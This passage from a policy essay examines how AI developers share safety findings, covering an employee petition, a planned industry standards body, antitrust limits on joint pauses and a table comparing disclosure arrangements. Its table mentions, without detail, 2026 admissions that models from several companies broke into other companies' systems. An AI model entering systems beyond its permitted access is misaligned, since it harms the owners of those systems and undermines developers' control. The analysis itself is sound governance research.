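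That evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of names. The Decoder quotes signatories who disagree about what they want. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. It is common knowledge that these people signed, but not what each would support.

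The signatories also said much less than they could have, and their petition contains no test results. Some employee of A must know p, because employees ran the tests. In the logic, that person could make p common knowledge without management's consent, but real employees usually have a duty of confidentiality.

Developers risk less by issuing general warnings than by making specific admissions. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk was drawing attention away from harms that AI already causes. She was responding to recent warnings by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI rather than to the petition, which is similarly general. The signatories say the leading companies believe AI research is about to become automated. Readers can check who signed the petition, but not whether that belief is correct.

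### A standards body that does not exist yet

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to make disclosure more regular. They had been discussing a standards body before Amodei publicly called for coordination on testing and auditing in September 2026, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. OpenAI confirmed the plan on 15 September, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies intended to go ahead without government oversight. They provisionally named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

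In late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan (2026) wrote in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the authority's enforcement powers were still unspecified. The companies modeled it on FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. FINRA answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the new body would have no government oversight.

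In *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李 writes that, according to The Information's sources, the proposed authority would write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, accredit independent auditors, support outside testing of models before release, and set out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary safety commitments. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself, which a US government centre already does to some extent.

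Reporting rules could change what silence means. If B had promised to report every break-in within 30 days, C could take 30 days of silence to mean there had been none. This works only if B would keep the promise even when reporting harmed it, which is why the missing enforcement powers matter. The rules must also define "incident" precisely. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will interpret a vague definition in different ways, while a very broad one will bury serious reports among trivial ones. With a vague definition, B could stay silent about a break-in and claim to have followed the rules.

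Accreditation would help readers decide which auditors to trust, but it would create a conflict of interest if the audited companies controlled it. Auditors who could lose accreditation by annoying the three founders would have a reason to keep quiet.

The authority could also be the intermediary that tells C "at least one developer has a finding" without saying which, but this would do little to protect the members of a group of only three.

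Membership is the most disputed part of the plan. Gold (2026) reported in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had advised President Trump against the idea. According to 李, opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had stalled an earlier White House plan for a joint public-private regulator, and the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. The first round of assessments would probably not cover Meta or many developers of open models, but the authority could include them later because it would write the criteria for which models count.

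Membership also limits what the authority's reports can reveal. For example, if only Meta has tested for some danger, no report can establish that the danger exists unless Meta takes part.

### What competitors may lawfully say together

The logic lets a group choose any combination of statements that its members know to be true, but US antitrust law limits that choice. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts more or less automatically condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output, whatever the reason for them. They judge most other agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. Federal agencies, states and private plaintiffs can sue.

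The offence is the agreement itself. If A publishes p, and B reads the report and independently decides to hold back a model, they have made no agreement. In the earlier email example, however, A's proposal and B's confirmation could be evidence of an illegal agreement to restrict output. Every confirmation that brings the companies a level closer to common knowledge of their plan also strengthens the case against them.

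Felstead considers several versions of a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Under this scheme, if a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses, and then other developers do too. Felstead reaches the following conclusions about these versions and about other forms of cooperation.

| What A and B do | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
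| Each decides for itself whether to pause | Little |
| They sign a contract to pause if either one's model fails | Considerable, because courts usually condemn limits on output automatically |
| Each separately promises a shared auditor to pause if either one's model fails | Still a risk, but with an argument for the rule of reason |
| Both pause because a law requires it | None |
| They test each other's models or share incident reports | Probably low |
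| They share release dates or pricing plans along with safety data | Higher, because this could help them coordinate commercially |

So the law gives developers plenty of freedom to state facts such as p, but much less to promise what they will do next. Stating a fact can still reveal a developer's plans, since a finding about an unreleased model may let a rival work out when the model will go on sale.

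Joint requests to the government are legally safer than joint promises. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1961, competitors have been largely free to lobby together, even for laws that would limit competition. Developers can therefore jointly ask the government to require a pause, although they could not safely agree on one among themselves.

Felstead doubts that genuine safety cooperation breaks the law, but he worries that legal uncertainty may be enough to deter it. He suggests several remedies, including that Congress extend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993. The act guarantees that courts will judge joint research under the rule of reason, and it lets companies that give notice limit their damages. It already seems to cover joint safety tests, but it excludes agreements to limit output, so he would add a narrow exception for safety pauses that are open, temporary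 and subject to review.

He also supports an exemption for exchanging information about the risks of frontier models, like the one Congress created for cybersecurity threats in 2015. Such an exemption would help with disclosure more than with pauses, because a promise to stop training is not obviously an exchange of information or assistance.

Without new legislation, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, and add a safe harbour for AI safety research. The old guidelines protected joint research if at least three independent efforts could compete with it. Felstead doubts that this test would help frontier developers, because there are so few of them. Developers could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter explaining how it would respond to a particular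 plan. Neither step would stop a private lawsuit.

On 21 September 2026, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* reported that plaintiffs had accused the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, at the potential expense of paying subscribers. Several of the companies' leaders had publicly supported pacing AI development that month, and OpenAI's representatives told reporters that the company had talked to Anthropic and Google about pausing it. Public statements like these can bring rivals close to a shared plan without private contact. A court would have to decide whether the companies had agreed on something or had only listened to one another.

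Developers asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. Trump administration officials suspected the companies of trying to protect themselves from competition, as the title of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* indicates. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and freedom from antitrust law, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

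The suspicion has some basis, because established companies can write safety standards that they already meet and newcomers cannot afford. 李 reports fears that the Standards Authority would make it harder for some competitors, especially developers of open models, to take part in setting standards. Fortune (2026) found similar fears about the White House's framework for testing models before release. Smaller developers thought it might favour closed models with the government's approval. These objections apply mainly to standards and pauses. A joint report that three models have a certain flaw does not keep anyone out of the market, unless their developers use it to argue for rules that only they can meet.

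Some antitrust specialists think the law needs little or no change. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work through existing routes than the debate over an antitrust exemption suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) surveyed antitrust experts about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities and found almost no support for an exemption passed by Congress. The most common view was that existing principles are adequate but guidance from the agencies would help.

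One of the Chamber's experts raised a more serious problem for pauses, the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. Engineers had defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work, and the Court rejected this defence. The expert thought the decision might prevent courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. If so, courts might find a voluntary pause unlawful even under the rule of reason, however dangerous the models were. Developers that only publish findings would face less legal risk, because they would not need to use safety to justify restricting competition.

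### The five arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who speaks | Who hears | At the same time? | Who can check it | What it costs the speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Member companies | Other members | No, sharing is continuous | Members, if they can reproduce a flaw | Some competitive and legal risk, which confidentiality reduces |
| Mutual tests in 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic, each about the other's models | Everyone | Yes | The company under test and, in part, anyone with access to the models | Staff time, and criticism from a rival |
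| Admissions of break-ins in 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, each about its own models | Everyone | No, they came out over several weeks | The companies whose systems the models entered, in part | Reputation and possible legal claims |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | More than 1,200 employees as individuals | Everyone | In effect, since all signed one text | Anyone can check the names, but not the claims about AI research | Probably little, since the text reveals no findings |
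| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Developers that it covers | Undecided | Undecided | Accredited auditors | The expense of compliance, and antitrust risk |
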